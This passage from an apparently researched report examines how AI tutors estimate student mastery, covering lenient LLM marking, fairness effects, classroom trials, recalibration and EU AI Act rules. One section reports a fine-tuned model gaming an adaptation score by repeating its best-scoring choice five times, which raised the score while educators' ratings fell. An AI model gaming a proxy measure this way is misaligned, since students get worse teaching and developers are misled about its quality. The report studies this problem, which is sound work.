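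Keeping the Bayesian formula and using a language model only to mark the answers doesn't remove the danger. In the example, a right answer multiplies the odds of mastery by $(1-S)/G = 4.5$, and a wrong answer divides them by $(1-G)/S = 8$. A student who lacks the skill will typically get two answers out of ten right, which reduces the odds to almost nothing. If the model accepts half of the wrong answers, the record will show six right and four wrong. The odds then change by a factor of

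$$\frac{4.5^6}{8^4} \approx 2$$

so they double, even before the learning step, although the student has learned nothing. More answers won't correct the estimate, because the marking errors favor mastery slightly more than the real evidence counts against it. The older models tested in TutorGym missed more than half of the wrong steps.

A designer could allow for lenient marking by raising $G$ to 0.60, since students without the skill would be marked right 60% of the time. But the designer would need to know how lenient the model is, and each answer marked right would then be much weaker evidence of mastery.

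### Mistakes the tutor never sees

These errors may never show up in ordinary practice data, because a tutor usually stops testing a skill once its estimate passes the threshold. Suppose 1,000 students start a skill that 300 of them already know, and an inflated estimate lets anyone move on after one right answer. With the same guess and slip rates as before, 270 of the 300 will answer correctly, and so will 140 of the other 700. The tutor will advance all 410. If 14 of the 140 learn the skill from that question, 126 students will have moved on without it.

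All 410 students have perfect records, so the tutor's logs contain no sign of the error. Asking each student one more question would reveal it, because only about 281 would answer correctly, compared with about 369 if all of them had mastered the skill.

An estimate that is too low leaves more evidence than one that is too high. If the tutor wrongly holds a student back, the student keeps answering questions, and a run of right answers conflicts with the low estimate. If the tutor wrongly advances a student, the student may later fail a problem that builds on the missing skill, but the tutor may count that failure against the new skill. A developer who studies the logs will therefore see more of the needless practice than of the premature advancement.

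Fitting a new model to the same logs can repeat the problem. In *Impact of Data Collection on Interpretation and Evaluation of Student Models*, Pelánek, Řihák and Papoušek discuss "mastery attrition bias", which occurs because students who reach the mastery threshold drop out of the data. The remaining students are increasingly those who struggle, so average accuracy can stay flat even while individual students improve. If the tutor declared mastery too early, the data also lack the later mistakes that would have revealed the error.

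In *Revisiting the Regularity of Student Learning Rate*, Lee, Klotz and colleagues (2026) reanalyzed 26 datasets to estimate how much students differ in how quickly they learn. With the same model, using only each student's first ten attempts at a skill raised the estimated spread in learning rates by a median of 118%. They did not study language models, but anyone who checks a tutor's predictions against incomplete practice records faces a similar difficulty, because the result can depend on which attempts are included.

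### Which students lose

Inflating every student's estimate by the same amount affects some students more than others. The next table uses the earlier threshold of 0.80 and inflation of 0.325, with estimates capped at 1. The last column shows how much the wrong decision adds to the expected loss, counting one episode of needless practice as 1.

| True chance of being ready | Inflated estimate | Better decision | Tutor's decision | Added cost |
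|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.95 | 1.00 | move on | move on | 0 |
| 0.85 | 1.00 | move on | move on | 0 |
| 0.70 | 1.00 | practice | move on | 0.5 |
| 0.50 | 0.825 | practice | move on | 1.5 |
| 0.30 | 0.625 | practice | practice | 0 |

The strongest students would have moved on anyway. The inflated estimate harms students whose mastery is between 0.475 and 0.80, because they move on too early. The weakest student in the table still gets more practice, but will move on at 0.475 instead of 0.80, perhaps after one lucky answer.

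Doroudi and Brunskill (2019), in *Fairer but Not Fair Enough*, found a similar pattern without any language model. They simulated slow learners, who had a 5% chance of learning a skill at each practice opportunity, and fast learners, who had a 30% chance. They fitted one Bayesian model to a mixture of the two, as a developer would with records from a whole school. With a mastery threshold of 0.95, that model moved 5.5% of the slow learners on before they had learned the skill, but only 0.3% of the fast ones. Giving every student the same fixed amount of practice would have been much worse, requiring about 46 unnecessary exercises per student on average to get the gap that small.

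This happened because the fitted learning rate, 9.6%, was too high for the slow learners and too low for the fast ones. Corbett and Anderson, who introduced Bayesian knowledge tracing in 1994, had already noticed that the method overestimated weaker students and gave them too little practice. The rule of moving on after three right answers in a row, which ASSISTments has used, did worse in the simulation. It advanced 10.3% of the slow learners and 0.9% of the fast ones before they had the skill.

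*Equity and Fairness of Bayesian Knowledge Tracing* (Tschiatschek, Knobelsdorf and Singla, 2022) extended this simulation to tutors whose model was wrong for a whole group of students. A tutor using the fast learners' model assumes after every exercise that a student without the skill had a 30% chance of learning it. The true chance for a slow learner is 5%, so each exercise inflates the tutor's estimate again. The table shows the results for one skill.

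| Tutor's model | Slow learners who learned the skill | Exercises per slow learner | Fast learners who learned the skill | Exercises per fast learner |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Slow learners' | 97% | 24 | 99.5% | 9.5 |
| Fast learners' | 61% | 14 | 97.5% | 6 |
| Fitted to both groups | 95% | 23.5 | 100% | 8 |

The optimistic model was right for the fast learners but left nearly four in ten slow learners without the skill. The pessimistic model gave each fast learner about three and a half unnecessary exercises. If we count only these two effects and assume equal numbers of slow and fast learners, the optimistic model does more harm when leaving one student without the skill is worse than assigning about ten unnecessary exercises.

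These simulations assume that some students learn six times as fast as others, which may exaggerate the gap. A 2023 study of 27 datasets, described by Lee and colleagues, found that students differ much more in what they know at the start than in how fast they learn. A student a quarter of the way up the range of starting knowledge needed about 13 practice opportunities to reach 80% accuracy, while one three quarters of the way up needed about 4. Lee and colleagues' reanalysis casts doubt on how similar the learning rates are, but the differences in starting knowledge remained. A tutor that overestimates what everyone knows at the start would still end practice too early for the students who need the most.

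A tutor can also overestimate strong students. When Doroudi and Brunskill simulated skills that improve gradually, the Bayesian tutor declared mastery while fast learners had only a 60% chance of answering correctly and slow learners had a 49% chance. Fitting a separate model to each group lowered these figures to 56% and 45%, leaving the gap unchanged. The optimism came from the wrong assumption that students learn a skill all at once, so matching the model to their speed did not remove it.

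A developer who compares groups only by AUC can miss such differences. In another simulation, Tschiatschek and colleagues built a model with an AUC of 0.67 for both groups of students. A tutor using it taught one group 75% of the skills and the other only 29%.

Forcing a model to predict equal results for two groups doesn't solve the problem either. In *Hiding a Gap Does Not Close It* (2026), the observed gap between two groups of Eedi pupils was 0.081, and an ordinary model predicted a gap of 0.076. A version altered to predict no average gap predicted almost none, but its error was about nine times the ordinary model's. A tutor using the altered version could overestimate students who were behind and give them less help, while its predictions appeared fair.

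### The cost of too much practice

A pessimistic tutor also harms students. GPT-4o-mini's predicted success rate was about 20 percentage points below the Eedi students' actual rate. If a tutor subtracted 0.20 from every estimate, no estimate could exceed 0.80, and no student would pass a threshold of 0.95. Students would practice skills they already had until they ran out of problems or gave up. That could bore them, and it would take time from skills they still lacked.

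In the records that Xia and colleagues used, for example, 164 middle school students practiced solving equations with a tutor. On average, each student simplified a division 18.3 times, including 9.8 times after the estimates showed mastery. But the students practiced more complex division only 4.1 times on average, and just 27% mastered it.

Xia and colleagues then simulated 10,000 students to test a remedy for overpractice called Fast-Forwarding. When a student has mastered all the skills in a problem's remaining steps, the tutor skips to the next problem. Fast-Forwarding reduced overpractice by 35.7% in a tutor that prioritized hard problems, while the measure of underpractice hardly changed (0.44 with Fast-Forwarding and 0.43 without). The reduction in overpractice was smaller with other ways of choosing problems, and in one case it was almost zero.

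The simulation shows that a tutor can waste less of students' time without moving them on too early, at least when its estimates are reasonable. The simulated tutor used Bayesian knowledge tracing with a mastery threshold of 0.95, and its estimates depended on simulated answers that were graded accurately. With inflated estimates, Fast-Forwarding would skip steps that students still needed to practice. The tutor would also miss their answers on those steps, which could have helped correct its estimates.

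Researchers also disagree about how much practice is unnecessary. Zhang and colleagues cite research in which overpractice made up as much as 58% of all practice in a poorly tuned system. But in their own data, students who finished a lesson at 0.98 or above did better in the next lesson than those who finished it between 0.95 and 0.98. They suggest that much of what researchers count as overpractice may help students learn later skills. The ALEKS experiment supports a more modest version of this claim, since an extra right answer improved later results only a little, and mainly for students who had struggled.

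### Expecting more of students

Another defense of optimism is that students may do better when their teachers expect more of them. In the best-known study, reported in *Pygmalion in the Classroom* (1968), Rosenthal and Jacobson told teachers at an American elementary school that a test had identified pupils who were about to make rapid progress. In fact, they had chosen the names at random. By the end of the year, the chosen pupils in the first two grades had gained more on an intelligence test than their classmates, but there was little difference among older pupils.

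Later research found weaker effects. Raudenbush's 1984 analysis of 18 such experiments found almost no effect when teachers had known their pupils for more than two weeks before receiving the false information. In *Teacher Expectations and Self-Fulfilling Prophecies* (2005), Jussim and Harber concluded that teachers' expectations do influence students, but usually only a little, and that expectations predict students' results mostly because they are accurate. The review also found that the effects may be larger for students from stigmatized groups, so low expectations could do the most harm to students already at a disadvantage.

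This is a good reason to worry about a pessimistic tutor, but only limited support for an optimistic one. Teachers who expect more of a student may set harder work, and they may also give more feedback and more chances to answer. A tutor with an inflated estimate sets harder work too, but it ends practice and withdraws hints. The student may not know the estimate is high, in which case it can't encourage them.

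"Expectation" can mean a belief about what a student will learn or about what the student can do now. A teacher can be confident that a student will learn to divide fractions and still recognize that the student can't do it yet. Similarly, an AI tutor can set the same goal for everyone, estimate current mastery accurately, and give students who start behind the extra practice they need to reach that goal.

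## What trials of AI tutors show about missed struggle

Trials with real students have not yet shown whether an optimistic tutor harms them. As of early December 2026, no published trial appears to have given one group a tutor that overestimated students and another group the same tutor with accurate estimates. In most trials, a test, a teacher or an answer key determined what the student did next, so a language model did not judge readiness. But several trials suggest that AI tutors miss struggling students because they wait for students to ask for help.

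### How few studies connect the estimate with what students learned

*Do LLM Tutors Actually Teach?* (Adak, Hazra and colleagues, 2026) examined 88 studies of conversational tutors, most of them published between 2022 and August 2026. It recorded whether each tutor estimated something about the student, such as a skill or a misconception, and whether that estimate changed what the tutor did next. It also recorded whether the tutor followed an explicit teaching strategy and whether the study measured a result afterward.

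| What the study contained | Studies out of 88 |
|---|---|
| An estimate of the student | 20 |
| An action that depended on the estimate | 14 |
| An explicit teaching strategy | 62 |
| A result for the student or the task | 34 |
| All four | 9 |
| A direct measure of learning in real students | 10 |

Only one study, a trial of a Python course in Taipei, both measured learning and had an explicit estimate of the student (the last two rows). The other nine studies that measured learning had no such estimate, so they can't show what happens when one is too high. Adak and colleagues counted unclear cases as absent, so the true counts may be slightly higher.

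A tutor may hardly use its estimate of how well a student will do. Adak and colleagues cite a 2025 benchmark by Borchers and Shou in which language models adapted their teaching only weakly to students' errors. An inflated estimate would do little damage in such a tutor, but the tutor would also respond poorly to a struggling student.

### A Python course that chose problems from estimates

*Effective Personalized AI Tutors via LLM-Guided Reinforcement Learning* (Chung, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) reports the Taipei trial. Students at ten high schools took a five-month course in 2025 with the same lessons and chatbot. The researchers randomly assigned each student to one of two groups. One group got practice problems in a fixed order from easy to hard. For the other group, an algorithm chose the difficulty of each new problem from four levels.

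The algorithm describes a student with three numbers: the starting level, the highest level the student could reach, and the speed of learning. It keeps many possible combinations of these numbers and gives each a probability. After every problem, it raises the probability of the combinations that best fit the student's work. It then simulates many sequences of future problems, finds the one with the best predicted performance, and assigns the first problem in that sequence.

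A language model provides part of the evidence by estimating how many serious attempts the student needed and how productive the student's conversation with the chatbot was. Estimates of mastery based only on right and wrong answers would have been too low. Students' first attempts at a program usually failed, often because of a typing error, so Bayesian knowledge tracing would never have rated any skill as mastered.

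Among the 770 students in the analysis, those with the adaptive sequence scored 0.15 standard deviations higher on a final written exam taken without AI. That gain would move a student from the 50th percentile to about the 56th.

This result shows that the estimates were good enough to improve on a fixed sequence, but not whether they were too high or too low. Chung and colleagues report that chats and code edits tracked learning more precisely than conventional measures did, but the estimates could still have been too high, just as a model with a high AUC can still overestimate students.

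The design also limited the harm that optimism could do. The language model described work the student had already done instead of predicting success, and the researchers had tuned the algorithm on data from an earlier group of students. Students had to solve each problem before continuing, and a program checked their solutions. A student could therefore have received a problem that was too hard because of an inflated estimate, but could not have skipped it.

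### Tutors that step in after an error

A tutor can also respond to struggle without predicting anything. In *Turning Errors into Successes*, 400 American adults practiced writing equations for problems about fences. One problem described a rectangular yard with 500 feet of fencing and a 10-foot gate. The correct equation is 2x + 2y − 10 = 500. Everyone did three problems, and the groups differed only in the feedback they got after each answer.

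In the tutoring group, Gemini 3.5 Flash responded to errors with guiding questions. If a participant still had no correct equation after six replies, the model gave the answer. The table shows the results of a test taken the same day and how strongly participants agreed, on a six-point scale, that the session had prepared them well.

| Feedback | Harder versions of practiced problems | Fence with a missing side | Several features combined | Minutes of practice | Felt prepared |
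|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Correct answer only | 41% | 66% | 46% | 6.8 | 3.80 |
| General explanation | 48% | 64% | 41% | 6.8 | 3.85 |
| Personalized explanation | 42% | 60% | 36% | 7.3 | 4.14 |
| Guiding questions | 54% | 66% | 42% | 13.3 | 4.67 |

The tutoring group beat the two explanation groups by 9 percentage points (0.24 standard deviations) on the practiced skills. The evidence is fairly weak (p = 0.048), and the group had no reliable advantage on the other two questions. Tutoring also took nearly twice as long, and the other groups might have caught up if they had spent the extra time on more problems.

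The experiment shows how a tutor that relies on observed errors could still overestimate students. On average, participants in the tutoring group solved 0.92 of the three problems alone and another 1.32 with help, so about 75% of their problems ended in a correct equation. They earned only 54% of the points on the test. The test problems were harder, which explains some of the gap, but a tutor that counted every assisted answer as mastery would probably have overestimated these participants.

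Participants who got explanations or guiding questions felt better prepared than those who saw only the correct answer, by 0.33 standard deviations on average, but they did not score reliably higher on the test. Asking participants how prepared they felt would therefore not have solved the problem, and letting students decide when to move on, as Rori did, risks a similar error.

A 2025 trial on Eedi with 165 British students aged 13 to 15 also used mistakes to trigger help. When a student's answer revealed a misconception, the platform provided a human tutor, prewritten hints, or LearnLM, a Google model adapted for teaching. According to *Research Notes*, students who had chatted with LearnLM later succeeded on 66% of harder topics, compared with 61% after human tutoring and 56% after hints.

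Human tutors reviewed LearnLM's messages before students saw them, although *Research Notes* takes this result as a sign that AI can teach reliably on its own. The tutors approved 76.4% of the messages with little or no editing and could substantially correct the rest. If the model sometimes missed a student's confusion, the tutors may have caught it.

### Tutors that wait for students to ask

The largest trial, reported in *One Click Away* (Oreopoulos and Low, 2026), took place in 18 middle schools in Tennessee between 2024 and 2026. Oreopoulos and Low randomly assigned some grades in each school to use Khan Academy with its AI tutor, Khanmigo, during remedial mathematics sessions. Khanmigo offered hints and questions. Khan Academy, not Khanmigo, set the students' level using their scores on a standardized test, and teachers could adjust it.

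Students in these grades gained about 0.06 to 0.08 standard deviations more per school year than those in the other grades. Oreopoulos and Low note that this is similar to the gain from Khan Academy practice without AI. Students rarely used the tutor, even when they needed help. In the second year, the median student sent it a message in 17% of the exercise sessions that included a mistake. Of the messages students sent, 14.5% contained a mathematical question or a step of reasoning.

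Khanmigo missed a great deal of struggle because, for most of the trial, it appeared as an icon that students had to click, not because it overestimated them. An accurate estimate of their mastery would have made little difference unless it had also prompted the tutor to step in.

Oreopoulos and Low also describe a smaller experiment in the same district that required some students to use an AI tutor after mistakes. Access to the tutor made students more accurate on the next question, but its effect on a short test a week later was small and uncertain. Chalkbeat, an education news site, describes what appears to be the same experiment and adds that students could move on only after a correct answer. This is one of the few cases in which researchers gave a delayed test to students who had worked under a rule for moving on, but the rule depended on the student's answer, not on a model's assessment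 of the student.

A trial by University of Cambridge researchers comes closest to observing the predicted harm. 张 (2026) describes it in *研究：AI辅导学生掌握难题方面表现不及教师*, a report for the Chinese news agency Xinhua. The researchers randomly assigned students aged 16 to 18 to work on two 20-minute rounds of hard mathematics problems with Khanmigo, a teacher, or a search engine with its AI features turned off. Students with a teacher solved the most problems. Afterward, 5.8% of them reported feeling stressed, compared with 19.2% of the Khanmigo group and 32% of the search group.

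Megan Ennion, who led the research, said that teachers were better at noticing confusion and frustration and adjusting their help. That would explain the results, but so would clearer explanations or the reassurance of talking to a person. The trial compared teachers and Khanmigo as a whole, so it can't show whether Khanmigo overestimated the students' understanding. It took place at a single school, and the analysis of answers included 149 students.

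Cambridge University Press & Assessment's *AI mathematics tutors weaker than human counterparts* (December 1, 2026) reports a study that similarly found AI mathematics teaching to be fast and largely accurate, but less effective than one-on-one human tutoring. Tes' *AI tutors 'less effective' than humans for teaching maths* (2026) reports that one AI tool struggled to give students high-quality feedback. This finding alone is not evidence of optimism, because a tutor can give poor feedback either by failing to detect a misunderstanding or by detecting it and explaining it badly.

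### When AI help makes practice look better than learning

A tutor's records can also be misleading if students had too much help. Oreopoulos and Low describe a 2025 experiment by Bastani and colleagues with high school students. Those with unrestricted access to GPT-4 solved more practice problems than other students but did worse on a later exam taken without it. A version that gave only guidance did not cause this harm.

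A tutor that estimated mastery from the unrestricted group's practice would have overestimated it, even if it had predicted every practice answer correctly, because it would have treated assisted answers as evidence of what students could do alone. Checking a model's predictions against a test taken without help would reveal this error, but checking them against more assisted practice would not.

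*Same researcher, opposite results* (Barshay, 2026) describes two studies, both led by Jing Liu at the University of Maryland, that show how much the results of AI tutoring can vary. In one, 15 of 30 Maryland professors, chosen at random, added an AI assistant to their courses in fall 2025. The assistant reduced students' engagement and lowered their grades. The professors presumably still set the pace of their courses, so an inflated estimate of students' mastery is an unlikely cause.

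The other study followed 6,000 middle school students in Arizona whose teachers could assign them problems on Goblins, a practice website with an AI tutor. Students who solved at least two problems a week scored 0.11 standard deviations higher on a year-end test than similar students who used it less or not at all. But the study was not randomized, so the more frequent users may have been more motivated. Teachers also chose the problems, so we can infer little from the result about how well an AI tutor would choose them.

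### What the makers of deployed tutors disclose

In the versions of Khanmigo, Goblins and Eedi used in these studies, test scores, teachers or students' answers determined most of what an estimate of mastery would otherwise determine. The results therefore don't show that a product works when a language model sets the pace or decides when a student has mastered the material.

Khan Academy says it tests changes to Khanmigo partly by measuring whether students get the next question right. It adopts a change if the "chance to win", apparently the probability that the new version is better, exceeds 0.95 and other important measures don't suffer. This is a useful check based on students' real answers, but it compares versions of the tutor, so it doesn't show whether the tutor judged a particular student correctly. Students who answer correctly right after getting help may also be unable to do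 so later.

According to Oreopoulos and Low, Khan Academy's leaders acknowledged that their tutor, Khanmigo, had been "a non-event" for most students, and in 2026 they responded to its low use by redesigning it to start automatically during practice. That should help it reach students who don't ask for help, but it also makes it more important that the tutor correctly judge who is struggling.

### What a trial of optimism would need

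The ALEKS experiment described earlier is a good design to follow because it changed only the threshold for mastery and then tested students on the same topics. Researchers could similarly give all students the same AI tutor, correct its estimates of student performance for a random half of them, and later test both groups without help.

Such a trial would have to be large. In ALEKS, the lower bar cost students who began with a wrong answer about 3 percentage points. Suppose optimism does the same damage on a test where scores have a standard deviation of 37 points, as they did on the harder fence problems. The effect would then be 3/37, or 0.081 standard deviations. For an 80% chance of detecting it at the usual 5% significance level, with two equal groups, the number of students needed is about

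$$N = \left(\frac{2 \times 2.8}{0.081}\right)^2 \approx 4{,}800$$

All 4,800 would have to be students who struggle at first, about six times as many students as the whole Taipei analysis included. Researchers could use fewer students by giving each one corrected estimates on some topics and uncorrected estimates on others, then comparing each student's results under the two conditions.

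## Ways to correct or contain the bias

To run such a trial, researchers would need a way to correct the tutor's estimates. The simplest is recalibration, which means comparing a model's predictions with a sample of students' actual answers and adjusting later predictions accordingly. Researchers could also estimate performance without the language model, or have the tutor collect better evidence before it acts.

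### Recalibration

Suppose a model predicts that 500 student answers each have a 0.90 chance of being right and that another 500 each have a 0.70 chance. The table shows the results and two ways of adjusting the predictions.

| Answers | Actually right | Original prediction | After a shift | After rescaling |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 500 | 52% | 0.90 | 0.60 | 0.52 |
| 500 | 48% | 0.70 | 0.40 | 0.48 |

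The average prediction is 0.80 and students get half the answers right, so the mean bias is +30 points. Subtracting 0.30 from every prediction removes it, but the model then overestimates the first group by 8 points and underestimates the second by 8. Rescaling also shrinks the differences between predictions. With $b$ for the base rate and $\bar p$ for the average prediction,

$$p_{\text{new}} = b + k\,(p - \bar p) = 0.50 + 0.2\,(p - 0.80)$$

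The factor $k$ is the gap between the two groups' success rates (0.04) divided by the gap between their predictions (0.20).

The rescaled predictions are perfectly calibrated but almost useless for finding students who need help. A tutor that offered help on the 500 answers with the lower prediction would reach 260 of the 500 failures, while choosing 500 answers at random would reach about 250. The AUC is 0.52 before and after the adjustments, because neither changes the order of the predictions. GPT-4.1's AUC on the chemistry students was about as low, so recalibration could have removed its optimism without helping it identify who was struggling. But a designer who sees predictions of 0.52 and 0.48 at least knows not to rely on them.

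Recalibration also works on yes-or-no predictions. By the figures calculated earlier for the Eedi comparison, students got about 77% of answers right when GPT-4o-mini predicted success and 57% when it predicted failure. A tutor could treat "Yes" as 0.77 and "No" as 0.57, which would remove the model's 20-point pessimism but keep the information in its predictions. The corresponding figures for Gemini 2.5 Flash-Lite are 0.69 and 0.50, and it answered "No" only about one time in eight.

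A correction from a small sample can be badly off. GPT-4.1's bias of 0.325 came from only ten students, and the margin of error is about 0.13 either way after allowing for the similarity of each student's attempts. The correction may also fail with a different class or prompt. If GPT-4.1 gave the same average prediction for a class that gets 70% of its answers right, subtracting 0.325 would make it underestimate that class by 34 points. With the long prompt, it would still overestimate the chemistry students by 14 points after the same correction. A developer therefore needs to measure the bias using answers from the students who will use the tutor, and measure it again after changing the model or the prompt.

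### Leaving the estimate to a trained model

A tutoring system can instead use the language model only to write hints and explanations. Ordinary software checks each answer against a key, and a knowledge-tracing model trained on student records updates the estimate of what the student knows. The software then uses that estimate to choose the next problem and the amount of help. Training on student records usually keeps the average prediction near the base rate of correct answers, and what the student says in conversation can't directly change the estimate.

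Language models can still contribute to such an estimate. For Eedi's own knowledge-tracing model, a small language model turns the text of each question, skill, explanation and misconception into a list of numbers. Eedi computes these lists once and stores them, so no language model runs when the tracing model makes a prediction. The added text made little difference in the Eedi comparison, where this model was barely more accurate than SAKT, which identifies questions only by number. But the test questions had all appeared in the training data, and text should help more with new questions, for which a model like SAKT has no records.

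Bhattacharyya and colleagues also estimated what each approach would cost for 100,000 students who each need 40 predictions a year.

| Model | Time per student | Cost per year |
|---|---|---|
| DKT, SAKT or Eedi's own model | under 0.25 seconds | under $2 |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash-Lite | 128 seconds | $1,230 |
| GPT-4o-mini | 3.1 seconds | $2,322 |
| Llama 1B | 1,599 seconds | $11,991 |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 3,299 seconds | $24,741 |

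The highest figure is only 25 cents per student. Llama and Qwen ran on a rented machine without a graphics processor, one prediction at a time, so a better setup would be much faster and might be cheaper. Cost matters more if a tutor compares many problems before choosing one. Comparing 50 each time with GPT-4o-mini would cost about $116,000 a year at the same price per prediction, whereas DKT calculates probabilities for all exercises at once. The estimates exclude the cost of training the specialized models and of collecting the 512,000 answers they learned from.

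Knowledge tracing is harder to apply to conversations, because a student's messages don't come with exercise numbers and marks. Bhattacharyya and colleagues cite a finding by Scarlatos and colleagues that combining language models with knowledge tracing gave better estimates of students' knowledge in tutoring dialogues than knowledge tracing alone. But if a language model also marks what the student says, lenient marking can inflate the estimate again.

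A language model given an accurate estimate of a student's mastery may not teach accordingly. Hooshyar and colleagues describe how Borchers and Shou tested this with 75 situations from real tutoring software. They removed one piece of information at a time from the prompt, such as the hints or the student's wrong steps, and collected 1,350 replies from GPT-4o and two Llama 3 models. Only removing the wrong steps reliably changed the replies. The models are old, but the result is a good reason to let software decide what a student does next instead of relying on the model to use a mastery estimate in the prompt.

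Hooshyar and colleagues recommend such combined systems, although their own experiment compared DKT and Llama separately. Eedi's own trained model was the most accurate in the Eedi comparison but still missed about half of the wrong answers. Doroudi and Brunskill's simulations showed that a model fitted to a whole school can still move slow learners on too early.

### Asking for evidence before a student moves on

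A tutor can rely less on predictions by requiring a right answer without hints before the student advances and testing the skill again later. In the earlier example, 126 of the 410 students who moved on after one right answer lacked the skill. A single retest question would catch about 101 of them and wrongly send back about 28 of the 284 who had the skill. The retests would also provide the unaided answers needed for recalibration, including answers from students who would otherwise have stopped practicing the skill.

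A student can reach the right answer through flawed reasoning, so a tutor can also ask for an explanation. In *The Correct Answer Trap*, Imran and Bulathwela propose two kinds of follow-up question for doubtful explanations. One is a similar problem on which the suspected misconception would lead to a wrong answer. The other asks about a step that the student left out.

The researchers argue that a false alarm does little harm if it only leads to a follow-up question, because explaining one's reasoning is good practice anyway. But the questions take time, and by their figures, Gemma 4 would ask about 390 of them per 1,000 right answers to reach 26 of the 27 students with flawed reasoning. The model wrote follow-up questions for seven of the flawed explanations, but no student has answered them, so the researchers don't know how many misconceptions the questions would uncover.

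Better test questions would make some of this work unnecessary. Imran and Bulathwela cite the mathematics teacher Craig Barton's principle that a student with a key misconception should not be able to answer a diagnostic question correctly. For example, replacing (−8) − (−5) with (−5) − (−8) would expose the false subtraction rule described earlier, without any language model.

### A tutor with limits set outside the language model

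*Teaching a Large Language Model Tutor to Withhold the Answer* (Pisan, 2026) describes a programming tutor that combines several of these checks. Pisan built it for two undergraduate data structures courses, with eight levels of help ranging from encouragement alone to a complete solution. Before each reply, ordinary code reads the student's stored record and sets the highest level the language model may use. This code never reads the student's messages, so a student can't raise the limit by asking.

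The tutor gives less help to students with higher recorded mastery, so an inflated record would reduce the help a student gets. Several rules protect the record. Only one component can change it, and a student may have to pass a short mastery exam before starting a goal with prerequisites. During the exam, the tutor gives almost no help on the goal being tested. Passing depends on a rubric score, and the student doesn't pass if the grader returns an unusable result. When students submit code, the system runs it against tests, and the language model only explains the results. A lenient rubric grader could still let a student through, but it can't overrule a failed code test.

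Pisan's tests, which used simulated students whose records marked every goal as mastered, revealed a problem with basing help on mastery. When one of these students showed faulty code and asked what was wrong, the limit on help was too low to allow a useful hint. Pisan added a rule that raises the limit whenever a message involves code, so evidence that the student is stuck overrides a high mastery estimate. Before the fixes, a checking model sent 43% of replies to genuine requests back for revision. This change and others, including a fix for invented citations, reduced that share to zero.

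Each round of tests had only about two dozen exchanges, all with scripted students. The tests show that the tutor can keep to its limits, but not that it records students' mastery accurately or that students learn more. Pisan plans a trial that will test students two weeks after a unit, without the tutor.

### Training a tutor toward a score

A developer might also try to train a tutor to adapt better by rewarding high scores on a measure of adaptation. Dominguez Figaredo and Fernández De la Cruz (2026), in *The learner who does not learn*, tested this and found that it can make teaching worse. They asked models to plan five activities for a described learner and make five choices for each activity, such as the kind of task and the amount of support. Their measure scores each choice from −1 to +1 by how well it suits the learner, then averages the scores.

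One study took 30 low-scoring plans by Gemini 3.1 Pro and fine-tuned Qwen3-32B to produce higher-scoring plans for the same learners. The average score rose from +0.05 to +0.42, but the average rating by 31 trained educators fell from 4.46 to 3.03 out of 5. Switching models doesn't explain the higher score, because Qwen's plans scored about the same as Gemini's before fine-tuning. The educators' ratings of eight unchanged plans stayed about the same.

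The measure scored every activity against the same description of the learner, as if the learner made no progress. The highest-scoring plan therefore repeated the best choice five times, and the fine-tuned model did this in every case. It also gave 200 new learners only repeated-practice tasks, whatever they already knew. Its score for choosing tasks fell from 0.24 to 0.04, but the average didn't show this drop because its scores on the other four choices improved.

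Some of the fall in ratings may have had another cause, since the fine-tuned model also wrote shorter, generic descriptions that hardly mentioned the learner. The measure may also have been poor from the start, because its scores were unrelated to the educators' ratings even before training. Still, a model could just as easily bring mean bias to zero in an unhelpful way, by predicting the base rate for every student, which would not help a tutor tell them apart.

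### What a developer should report

One number is not enough to judge whether a tutor's estimates are safe to use. A useful audit would report the model's version, the prompt, the answer format and at least the following:

| Result | How to measure it |
|---|---|
| Natural base rate | Share of right answers in ordinary use, before any balancing of the data |
| Mean bias | From the model's stated probabilities, on those same answers |
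| Accuracy by outcome | On those same answers, with the cutoff stated |
| Results for weak students | Mean bias and accuracy by outcome for students with low earlier scores |
| Behavior over time | Mean bias at each stage of practice, share of updates in the wrong direction, and results on a later unaided test |

Hooshyar and colleagues covered much of this list. They kept the natural base rate and reported both accuracy by outcome and updates in the wrong direction, but they did not report the average predicted probability or results for students with low earlier scores.

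Developers should identify weak students from answers given before the test period. Suppose every student has a 0.70 chance of answering each question correctly, and a model predicts exactly that. On a ten-question test, the lowest-scoring quarter will average about 52% through bad luck alone. If developers use the same test to pick out weak students and check the predictions, the model will seem 18 points too optimistic about them.

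Each group also has to be large enough. Measuring a group's success rate to within 5 points takes about 70 students with 20 answers each, if answers by the same student are as similar as they were in the chemistry sessions. Reporting the direction of wrong updates also matters, because an estimate that rises after a wrong answer can move a student on too early, and one that falls after a right answer can lead to overpractice.

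### Rules under the EU AI Act

The European Union's AI Act places extra requirements on AI systems it classifies as high-risk. Its list, which Limante (2026) quotes, includes systems meant to assess what students at schools and training institutions have learned, including when the results are used "to steer the learning process". On a plain reading, this could cover an AI tutor that assesses mastery and then chooses the next problem.

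The European Commission's *Draft Commission guidelines on the classification of high-risk AI systems* (2026), published for consultation, interpret the wording more narrowly, limiting this category to evaluations that count toward a grade, a qualification or a similar final decision. This would generally exclude tutors that only give feedback or adjust exercise difficulty, but not a tutor whose progress reports help a teacher decide grades, even if its main purpose was to support learning.

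A separate category covers systems that assess which level of education a student should receive. The Commission's draft gives examples such as advancing a student to the next grade or a higher-level course. It also mentions choosing the most suitable "training module", so it is unclear how large a decision a tutor can make before falling into this category. Having a teacher approve each decision would not by itself take the tutor out of the category. Hooshyar and colleagues describe school education in general as high-risk under the Act, a broader reading than the draft's. As of early December 2026, the Commission does not appear to have published a final version.

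The requirements for these systems do not apply until December 2, 2027, the starting date set by the European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026), adopted in July. The European Parliament's *AI Act* (2025), a timeline updated in October 2026, gives late technical standards as one reason for the delay. A high-risk system already on the market by the starting date will be covered only if its design later changes significantly, although systems intended for public authorities must comply by August 2, 2030. Developers often replace the language model behind a tutor, and the regulation's provision on existing systems doesn't specify whether that counts as a significant change.
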